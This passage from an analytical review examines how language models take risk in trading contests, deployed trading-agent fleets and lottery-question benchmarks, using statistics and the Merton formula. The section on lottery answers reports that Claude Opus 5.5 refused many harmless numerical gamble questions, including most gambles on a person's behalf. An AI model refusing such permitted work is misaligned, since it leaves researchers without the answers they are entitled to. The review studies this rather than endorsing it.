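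A trader in these contracts puts up a deposit, called margin, for each position. The exchange's leverage figure is the position's size divided by its margin, which differs from the leverage of the whole account. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259 and an existing position of $12,387 in the coin XRP. It bought 0.62 bitcoin for about $67,000 at a leverage setting of 20, which tied up about $3,350 as margin, but its positions then totaled 7.7 times the account's value.

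Claude set one automatic exit 1.5 per cent below the purchase price, where it would have lost about a tenth of the account, and another 2.8 per cent above the purchase price. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Nof1's software prompted Claude for a decision 443 times, and Claude held each time. The price then reached the upper exit, and Claude made a profit of about $1,840, or 18 per cent of the account, but it finished the season with a large loss.

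The sources disagree about the size of the returns. The table compares the returns given in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the contests, with those implied by the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return, Sina | Return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
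| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also gives GPT-5's loss as 63 per cent. The six models together lost between 28 and 30 per cent on either set of figures.

The models' trading habits differed more consistently than their results. Sina reports that Qwen made 43 trades while Gemini made 238, with leverage capped at 20x. According to Nof1, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini went short much more often than the others, and Claude rarely did. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's, and Nof1 saw the same pattern in position sizes in trial runs before the contest.

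Qwen's large positions may not reflect a taste for risk, though. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by rewriting the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions, introducing leverage, and tying position size to the model's stated confidence. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, so Qwen may have taken the largest positions because it followed the sizing rule.

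Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order. A model that mistakes a fall for a rise will go long even if it is no more willing to take risks than before.

### Four contests in shares

ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported that Nof1's next season, 1.5, began on 19 November 2025 with eight models and $320,000. The models traded tokens that track American technology shares. Each model had $10,000 in each of four contests, which ran side by side for two weeks. The baseline contest added news and memory. In the other three, Nof1 told the models to protect their capital, showed them their rivals' results, or required high leverage in every trade, respectively.

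Business Standard reports that the models together lost about a third of the money and that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit. In the contest that showed models their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 traded 158 times and Qwen 1,418 times. Sina reports that Grok returned 34.6 per cent in that contest, the best result of the season, but 12.1 per cent across all four contests. If the 12.1 per cent is a simple average, Grok's average return in the other three was less than 5 per cent.

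Frequent trading is costly even when the trades are well chosen. If each trade involved half the account and cost 0.05 per cent of the amount traded, 158 trades would cost about 4 per cent of the account and 1,418 would cost about 35 per cent, ignoring changes in the account's value. Real costs depended on the size of each trade, which the published totals don't include.

Seasons are also hard to compare because Nof1 changed the assets, the data and the prompt between them. Qwen made 43 trades in 17 days of cryptocurrency trading and 1,418 in two weeks of share trading, and we can't tell which change caused the increase. The models' preferences for long or short positions changed less. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that Claude again mostly went long and that Gemini was again willing to go short.

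The 32 accounts held the same few shares over the same two weeks, so they are not independent tests, but the wider record shows a similar pattern. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Luck alone would usually produce a profitable winner. If each of eight models had only a 30 per cent chance of a profit, independently of the others, at least one would make a profit 94 per cent of the time.

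Nof1 has planned a second full season with web search, more time to reason and longer contests. The season had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

### Separating luck from risk-taking

When one day's return doesn't depend on the last, the variances of the daily returns add up, so volatility grows with the square root of time. For an asset with daily volatility σ, held at account leverage $L$ for $T$ days, the standard deviation of the account's return is roughly

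$$L\,\sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

A daily volatility of 3 per cent amounts to 3 × √10 = 9.5 per cent over ten days without leverage, and about 47 per cent at fivefold leverage. At that leverage, an agent that chose its direction at random would gain or lose more than 47 per cent about a third of the time. The six returns that Sina gives for the first season have a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, which luck and leverage could easily produce.

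Leverage also makes a loss the typical outcome. An unskilled agent that resets its leverage to five every day has an average return of zero before fees, because a few large gains offset many moderate losses, but its median return over ten days is about −11 per cent. Most models in a highly leveraged contest would therefore lose money even if their forecasts were no worse than chance.

Suppose instead that an agent really does have skill, and that its choices earn 0.1 per cent a day, or about 44 per cent a year. Its expected gain after $T$ days is $\mu T$, where μ is the daily gain. This becomes twice as large as the noise when

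$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2 \times 3}{0.1}\right)^2 = 3{,}600 \text{ days},$$

which is nearly ten years. Higher leverage doesn't shorten the wait, because it multiplies the gain and the noise equally.

The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) tests the role of luck by simulating random trades in the same six coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. Around 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. About 10 per cent of the random runs did as well as the better of the two. The contest had six entrants, and the chance that at least one of six random traders would do that well is as high as 47 per cent if their results are independent. DeepSeek's lead was also short-lived. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* shows it up 46 per cent shortly before the end, and it finished up 5 per cent.

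A ranking after two weeks is therefore almost useless as a measure of skill. Leverage, turnover and direction are much easier to measure because every order reveals them, whatever the price does next. A few dozen orders are enough to show that a model hardly ever goes short, but not whether it expects prices to rise or is following something in the prompt.

### Two fleets of deployed agents

Contests involve a handful of accounts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much larger record. The researchers belong to DX Research Group, which built and operates both systems they describe. The results are unflattering to their own agents, and they list three earlier findings that they had to retract. But outsiders can't inspect the newer system's raw records, and the main conclusion, that the software around a model matters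 more than the model, suits a group that builds such software.

In the first system, 3,505 agents running on one Qwen model traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each trade cost 2.3 per cent in fees. The median account lost about half its value, and 16 per cent finished in profit.

The second system ran from June 2026 and had 91 to 117 agents active at a time, nearly all of them on another Qwen model. They traded perpetual futures on about 100 assets, mostly with $10,000 of simulated money at live prices. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's volatility over the preceding day. The table shows the least and most volatile groups. Liquidation means the exchange closes a position because losses have used up nearly all its margin.

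| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly volatility | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage setting | 5 | 5 |
| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Share ending in liquidation | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the last group, but the leverage setting was the same and the positions were larger. Under the Merton formula, an investor with a constant γ who expected the same return from both groups would hold a position about 32 times smaller in the more volatile one. If the expected return rose in proportion to volatility, the position should still be 5.7 times smaller.

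This is strong evidence that the system ignored volatility, but it isn't good evidence of the model's own attitude to risk. Users set a risk level from 1 to 5 and could also specify leverage in their written instructions, and the agents mostly followed both. Persistent differences between agents accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in leverage. Users may also have chosen bolder settings with simulated money than they would have with their savings.

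A leverage setting of 5 can also put only a small part of an account at risk. A $5,000 position with $1,000 of margin can lose roughly that $1,000 before liquidation, which is a tenth of a $10,000 account. In August, the median agent's positions added up to only about a tenth of its account, though this was still four to five times the figure for a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

Asking the agents to think about the danger did not help. Agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45 per cent of the turns in which they opened a position. Those positions were no smaller than the others, and they were liquidated more often (5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent). Barton and colleagues suggest that agents wrote out this distance mainly when they already intended an aggressive trade.

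The agents also bought assets that had just risen, as the trend-following agents in simulated markets did. They opened positions after a rise of more than 0.75 per cent in an hour 2.5 times as often as they would have if they had picked moments at random. Part of this habit came from the software's list of the three biggest gainers. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset just inside that list as one just outside it.

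### Gains that turned into losses

Of the 6,400 positions, 43.2 per cent were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point within a day of opening, and 49.3 per cent of those closed at a loss. The agents seem to have held their winners until the gains disappeared, whereas the disposition effect would have led them to sell winners too early.

Chance alone could produce the first figure. A price that moves at random, with no trend, is twice as likely to touch a level during the day as to finish beyond it. In the third-calmest group, hourly volatility was 0.70 per cent, or 0.70 × √24 = 3.4 per cent over a day. At that volatility, the price finishes more than 3 per cent up about 19 per cent of the time, so it touches that level about 38 per cent of the time. Averaged over all six groups, the chance of touching it is about 42 per cent, almost exactly what Barton and colleagues observed.

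Many of these agents had probably sold before the price got that far. In a sample from August, the median position lasted two hours, and the same calculation puts the chance of reaching a 3 per cent gain within two hours at about 6 per cent. If the 43.2 per cent includes rises that came after the sale, some of the agents that "gave back" a gain had sold before it occurred.

The agents also stated exit rules for about 83 per cent of new positions, giving both a stop (a price at which to accept a loss) and a target for taking profit. The software didn't always enforce these rules. In one 48-hour period, a technical limit left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

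Barton and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every position had closed automatically at a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. The average result per position would have improved by 0.39 percentage points. About 60 per cent of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, so the rule helped mainly by cutting large losses. It would not have protected smaller gains, because a position that gained 3 per cent could still have fallen back and closed at a 2 per cent loss. None of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable.

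Poorly enforced exits and ordinary price noise therefore explain the record better than a reluctance to sell winners does. Researchers could test for such a reluctance by applying Odean's measure to these agents. Positions held for more than a day did better than those held for less than an hour, which is the opposite of what the disposition effect would tend to produce. But stop orders create the same pattern by closing losing positions quickly.

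### Replaying one situation with several models

Barton and colleagues also measured how much of a live result is noise. They ran pairs of agents with identical instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart. One pair finished at −$88 and +$21, another at +$17 and −$38, and a third at +$9 and −$75. In a separate comparison, identical prompts produced results about $3,500 apart.

To compare models more fairly, the researchers saved 416 situations from seven days of trading and gave each one to three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus. Each model received the same market data and account, which removed most of the differences due to luck and user settings. The researchers scored each decision by how far its result fell short of the best achievable in that situation. The average shortfall was between 2.63 and 2.64 per cent for all three models, and differences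 this small could easily be due to chance.

That doesn't mean the models are equally good traders in general. In a related test that forced them to trade, their choices were no better than random picks, so a better model had little chance to stand out. When Barton and colleagues repeated a situation three times in the same test, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 per cent of cases, and the two Qwen models in 90 to 95 per cent. A single order from one of the Qwen models is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if asked again. Such repeats could also show how much each model stakes in an identical situation, which would measure risk-taking more directly than profits do, but Barton and colleagues report only the choices and their results.

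## Comparing trading behaviour with answers to lottery questions

Lottery questions are much cheaper to run than repeated market replays. If the answers predicted how much risk a model takes when trading, a bank could use them to screen models before trusting any of them with money. Testing this requires converting each lottery answer into a predicted portfolio and comparing it with the portfolio the same model builds.

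### From a certainty equivalent to a portfolio

1. Offer the model a gamble against a range of sure amounts and find its certainty equivalent.
2. Calculate the relative risk aversion, γ, that would produce that certainty equivalent.
3. Put γ into the Merton formula to predict the share of wealth the model should hold in a risky asset.
4. Let the same model trade that asset over many rounds and record the share it holds.
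5. Record its forecasts of return and volatility, and repeat step 3 with those instead of the true figures. Otherwise, a gloomy forecast looks like caution.

The second step is the weakest, because the result depends on the wealth assumed. Take the 7.57 tokens that Mikaelson and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 on an even chance of 20 or nothing. If the model already owns $W$ tokens, γ is the number that solves

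$$\frac{(W+20)^{1-\gamma}+W^{1-\gamma}}{2}=(W+7.57)^{1-\gamma}.$$

With no other wealth, this reduces to 7.57/20 = 0.5^(1/(1−γ)), which gives a γ of 0.29. For any other level of wealth, the equation has to be solved numerically. The table shows γ for four levels of wealth and the share each γ predicts for an asset with an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent.

| Wealth before the gamble (tokens) | Implied γ | Predicted risky share |
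|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | over 400%, or 100% without borrowing |
| 20 | 1.43 | 87% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 2.5% |

Suppose GPT-4.1 then trades and keeps about a quarter of its money in the asset. A researcher who used the first row would conclude that the model takes far less risk when trading than when answering lottery questions, while one who used the third row would find an almost perfect match. A mismatch may therefore come from the translation rather than from the model.

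Putting the trading agent's balance in the lottery prompt as well would remove much of the guesswork, although the model might ignore it there.

The predicted share is also sensitive to small errors in the certainty equivalent. The sure amounts rise one token at a time, so the true certainty equivalent of a model that switches abruptly could be up to half a token above or below the estimate. At a wealth of 100 tokens, a half-token error changes GPT-4.1's γ to 4.3 or 6.7, and its predicted share to 29 or 19 per cent respectively.

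Researchers can also estimate γ from the trading record. Under the Merton formula, each extra percentage point of forecast return should raise the risky share by 1/(γσ²) points. At a volatility of 20 per cent, that is 12.5 points for a γ of 2 and 4.5 points for a γ of 5.5. If an agent's forecasts vary from round to round while its view of volatility stays the same, researchers can calculate γ from the slope of the risky share against forecast return and compare it with the lottery estimate.

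### Lottery answers from current models

Mikaelson and colleagues published their benchmark in November 2026. In its basic test, a model faces eleven choices, each with a different sure amount, and makes each choice 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to how often the model takes the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses one half.

OpenAI's full-size models have become steadily less cautious on this test. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would score the same as GPT-5.6 on a menu of whole numbers, and the error ranges support this reading. Several models score 9.50 with a 95% interval of 9.02 to 9.98, so their answers show only that they switch somewhere between 9 and 10. Taking 9.49 literally and assuming a wealth of 100 tokens gives a γ of about 1.1, which would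 wrongly suggest that a risk-neutral model is close to a Kelly bettor.

The researchers also asked nine models to play for themselves and on behalf of a person, with the tokens worth nothing in either case.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, playing for itself | Certainty equivalent, playing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
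| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |

On lottery questions, most of the models are close to risk-neutral when they play for themselves. Claude Opus 5 is a little cautious, and Llama 4 Maverick is a little bold. But a trading agent usually manages somebody else's money, and Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 become much more cautious when they play for a person.

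Making the person's tokens worth $10 each lowered Gemini's certainty equivalent by another 0.67, to about 8.4. At a wealth of 100 tokens, that implies a γ of about 3.5 and a risky share of 36 per cent. When Gemini received the tokens itself, its answers were consistent with investing everything in the risky asset. GPT-5.6 gave the same answers regardless of who received the tokens or what they were worth.

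Opus 5 is also the least stable of the four models that the researchers tested with their full set of rewordings. They describe it as the most stable, but it has the highest scores on measures where a higher score means more variation. Its certainty equivalent has a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between repeated runs, compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The certainty equivalent also changes by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model sees all the sure amounts together or one at a time. At a wealth of 100 tokens, that difference alone changes γ by about 3.

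Claude Opus 5.5 has no usable score because it refused too many questions, including 69 per cent of those in which it gambled on a person's behalf and up to a third of some sets of bare numerical gambles. In one scenario, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion in their introduction, but later suggest that the wording triggers them. Wording explains the effect of order much better than risk aversion does. Opus 5.5 also ran trading agents in Fayaz and colleagues' test with simulated money, so a model that refuses lottery questions may still trade.

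### Larger stakes and a pension fund

A model that is risk-neutral when 20 tokens are at stake may not be when the stake is $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues tested gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each paying half or one and a half times its expected value. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10 but accepted 8 per cent less than the expected value at $10 million. The discount grew from about 5 to 15 per cent for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

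If the gamble is each model's only wealth, Sonnet 5's γ rises from about 0.7 to 1.9, and its predicted share in the example asset falls from 100 to 66 per cent. The other three models are still predicted to be fully invested, even at the highest stakes.

A constant γ could explain a discount that appears only at large stakes, since $10 million, unlike $10, is large compared with most people's wealth. But it can't easily explain a 5 per cent discount on a $10 gamble, which implies a γ of about 40 for someone with $1,000. Either the models answer as though they own nothing else, or they apply a general caution that has little to do with wealth.

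In the benchmark question most relevant to trading, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a sure return and one with an even chance of returning 12 or 2 per cent a year for a decade. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse on this question, although both were risk-neutral about their own tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro also became more cautious. Only this one of the battery's 21 situations clearly shifted any of the three models from its answers to questions containing only numbers.

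The researchers treat a sure return of 7 per cent, the average of 12 and 2, as the neutral switching point, which overlooks compounding. Over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12 per cent and $1.22 at 2 per cent. The average, $2.16, is what a sure return of 8 per cent would produce. A manager who cares only about the average final sum should therefore gamble unless the sure fund pays at least 8 per cent. A manager who switches at 7 per cent has a γ of 0.9.

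The researchers call a model risk-averse if it accepts a sure return more than 20 per cent below the average, which here means below 5.6 per cent. Such a model has a γ of at least 2.2 and would invest at most 57 per cent in the example asset. GPT-5.6's answers to the token question therefore predict that it will invest everything, while its answers to the pension question predict that it will invest little more than half.

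However, the pension question may measure something other than attitude to risk. In one reply, Opus 5 calculated that the risky fund had the higher average return, then chose the sure one because the pension fund owes teachers fixed pensions. An agent told to maximise profit has no such obligation.

Mikaelson and colleagues also looked at why newer models are more neutral. They had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against the expected value and a sample of choices that followed it. Older models could usually calculate the expected value but often based their choice on the scenario instead. Newer models tended to go directly to the calculation. Among choices that followed the expected value, the share whose reasoning ignored the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

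This is a reason to doubt that risk neutrality carries over to trading, where models aren't given odds to multiply. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model decides. Earlier work that Mikaelson and colleagues cite supports their warning about agents. It found that models' stated preferences correlated only weakly with their behaviour.

### Stated attitudes that match investment answers

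Some studies find that a model's stated attitude to risk predicts how it invests. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and then how much of $10 they would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. Models that called themselves more risk-loving invested more, and the relationship held when the sum was 10 or 50 times larger.

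However, the investment question can't measure how cautious a model is, because an even chance of doubling or losing the money has an expected profit of zero. Any risk-averse investor (γ above zero) should invest nothing, a risk-neutral one should be indifferent, and a risk-loving one should invest everything. A model that describes itself as risk-averse but invests $3 is therefore inconsistent, even if it invests less than a model that describes itself as risk-loving. The self-description and the investment also both come from short questions in plain words, so the match between them may show only that models use those words consistently.

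Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's attitude to risk changed how it invested. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Afterwards it called itself risk-averse in 98 per cent of replies, invested less of its money, and shifted towards Treasury notes when dividing funds between them and American shares. Instructions to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

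This is better evidence than the comparison across models, because the same training moved both kinds of answer in the same direction. But the training may also have given the model a habit of low or neutral answers, which would explain some of its apparent caution. When it read companies' earnings calls and scored their investment plans, its average score fell from 0.124 before the training to 0.001 after it, and the scores on their own no longer predicted later spending.

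In July 2026, Sun and colleagues compared how boldly models and people acted at a given danger score in three tasks: steering a drone, assigning priorities to patients and dividing money among assets. Each task offered five levels of boldness, which the researchers used to rank six models. Five kept the same order relative to each other in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

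The researchers removed Grok 4 after seeing the results, which usually makes a finding look better than it is, but it doesn't matter much here. If the rankings were random, the chance of five given models having the same order in three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. Because the researchers could have dropped any one of the six models, the chance of finding such a match rises to at most 1 in 2,400.

A stable ranking might still reflect how the models use the danger scale. A model that tends to score dangers high will look bold, because it takes the same action at a higher stated danger than other models. This tendency could carry over from drone tasks to portfolio tasks even if the model's attitude to risk did not. The 100 human participants spanned a wider range of attitudes than the six models.

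Sun and colleagues' portfolio task is closer to trading than a lottery is, but the model's memory was reset after every trial, so it never had to decide what to do after its own loss. The study supports the idea that a model can have a consistent attitude to risk, but it included no lottery questions, so it doesn't show that a certainty equivalent would reveal that attitude.

Stated attitudes also depend on who the prompt says the investor is. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave a questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's average risk-tolerance score was 24.7 when the prompt described it only as an individual investor, 13.2 when the prompt described a person of below-average wealth, and 29.6 when the person had above-average wealth. A trading agent's prompt may include a persona and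 always includes some account of its holdings, so the default score may not apply to it. One of the five risk questions asks which investments the respondent has owned, and a language model has no true answer to that.

### Self-descriptions that do not reach behaviour

*Representational Control*, published in October 2026, tests the link between self-description and behaviour by steering models internally, as Lee and colleagues did in their gambling experiments. The researchers used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

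The researchers built some directions from descriptions of risk-taking people and others from the models' own choices in a task. They measured the directions' effects on two personality questionnaires and two games. In one game, the player turns over cards for points and decides when to stop. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The researchers counted an effect only if it was far larger than that of random directions.

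*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* gives strong evidence that self-description and play can change separately in these models. Directions built from personality descriptions changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed play in none of 40. Directions built from a model's own choices changed play in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Combined directions could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it played more boldly, or the reverse, and these attempts succeeded in 69 to 89 per cent of cases.

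That doesn't prove they are unrelated when nobody intervenes, because two behaviours can come from the same training and still respond to different interventions. The models are also small, and neither game is a market.

The most troubling result for lottery questions may be that a direction built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other. Both games measure behaviour, and both involve continuing for a reward at the risk of losing it. If a change in risk-taking hardly carries over from a card game to a balloon game, there is little reason to assume it would carry over from lotteries to portfolios.

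### A cautious bid that is not caution

A model may give a cautious answer to a gamble without weighing the risk. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, 28 models stated the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg coin-tossing game, with prizes starting at $2. With some randomness in the output, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10, so the models appeared to share human caution.

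The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21, and 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value. Yet the original game is at least as good as the limited one, since it pays the same after an early head and more after a long run of tails. No attitude to risk can justify paying $10 for the better game and $21 for the worse one. The models seem to have calculated an answer when the expected value was finite, but given a conventional one when it was infinite.

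In another variant, the prompt gave the player either $100 or $10,000. A player with a γ of 1 would pay about $8 with $100 and $14 with $10,000, but many of the models changed their bids little or inconsistently. If a model's answer to a lottery question doesn't depend on its stated wealth, no single choice of wealth in the translation table is right, and a γ calculated from that answer may not apply to an agent whose balance changes every round.

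### Beliefs and the choices that follow them

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) measured beliefs and choices separately in a short investment task. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock paid $10 three times in four, and a bad one paid it one time in four. Each model made six choices about the same stock, saw what the stock paid after each one, and then estimated the chance that it was good.

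A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so a stock with probability $p$ of being good earns an average of $10p - 5$ dollars. This beats the bond only when $p$ is above 80 per cent. If good and bad stocks are equally common, one $10 payoff raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90. A risk-neutral investor should therefore hold the bond until the good payoffs outnumber the bad ones by two.

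Before each choice, the model saw an unrelated picture and described what it brought to mind. Replacing a negative picture with a positive one made the model 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock, while its stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct ones. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models. Two models that agree on the odds may therefore hold different numbers of shares for reasons other than their attitudes to risk.

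The finding about beliefs depends on the order of the questions. In the main experiment, the model chose soon after seeing the picture and answered the probability question later, after the payoff. When Zheng put the probability question directly after the picture, both probabilities and choices shifted. The picture may have its greatest effect on whatever the model writes next. If so, a vivid news story could also shift a trading agent's forecast when it comes just before the forecast in the prompt.

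Ouyang and Sui measured the link between forecasts and trades in their share market. With their full set of controls, an agent was 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer when the forecast return for the current period was 10 percentage points higher. For the same difference in a forecast ten periods ahead, the increase was 2.2 percentage points.

Their claim that this link is tighter than among human investors relies on comparing two different measures. Their regression predicts whether the agent bought more than it sold, while the human figures concern the share of wealth in risky assets. In the regression, an agent that buys one share counts the same as one that spends all its cash. The results show that forecasts predict the direction of trades, but not that agents adjust the size of their positions more than people do. The slope needed to estimate γ can't be obtained from these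 results either.

The agents' written plans also predicted their trading well. An agent whose notes leaned towards buying was about 40 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period than one whose notes leaned towards selling. The agent is therefore partly following its own written instructions, which has no equivalent in a lottery question.

### Lotteries and trading in the same models

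No published study appears to have measured both certainty equivalents and multi-round trading in the same models and tested whether one predicts the other. Henning and colleagues' study included a share market and lottery questions, but only the human participants answered the lottery questions.

Zheng's experiment comes closest to making this comparison. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news, either positive or negative. Copies trained on positive news chose the stock 59 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those trained on negative news. The positive-news copies also invested more in one-shot tasks that economists use to measure attitudes to risk. The training therefore moved both kinds of behaviour in the same direction. But the six stock choices aren't trading, because the model can't choose how much to invest and its earlier losses don't limit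 what it can do next.

The choices in that experiment also do not look cautious. If good and bad stocks are equally common, a risk-neutral investor with correct beliefs would choose the stock in only about 21 per cent of trials, and both copies chose it more often. In Mikaelson and colleagues' lottery test, the earliest of OpenAI's "mini" models, presumably GPT-4o mini, had a certainty equivalent of 7.23, which is clearly cautious. The extra training and the pictures could explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence that the two measures disagree.

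Matching models by name across other studies doesn't help much either. DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested in both Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark and PortBench, but PortBench specified how much risk each client would accept. The model's PortBench portfolios therefore show how it handled those instructions more than what it would choose without them.

A direct test could turn a lottery question into a trading task one change at a time. The model would first answer lottery questions with a stated balance, then divide that balance between cash and an asset with stated odds. Next, a list of past payoffs would replace the odds. Finally, the model would repeat the decision over many rounds, carrying its gains and losses forward. If its γ changed sharply at one of these stages, the researcher would know where the lottery answers stopped being useful.

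Models that look risk-neutral would be the best subjects, because a γ of zero implies the same choices at any level of wealth. Such a model should put everything into any asset that it expects to beat cash. But the lottery menu would need finer steps. At a wealth of 100 tokens, a model that switches between 9 and 10 tokens could have a γ anywhere from zero to 2.2, and at 2.2 it should hold only 57 per cent in the example asset. Adding sure amounts such as 9.8 and 9.9 would narrow that range enough to make the prediction worth testing.
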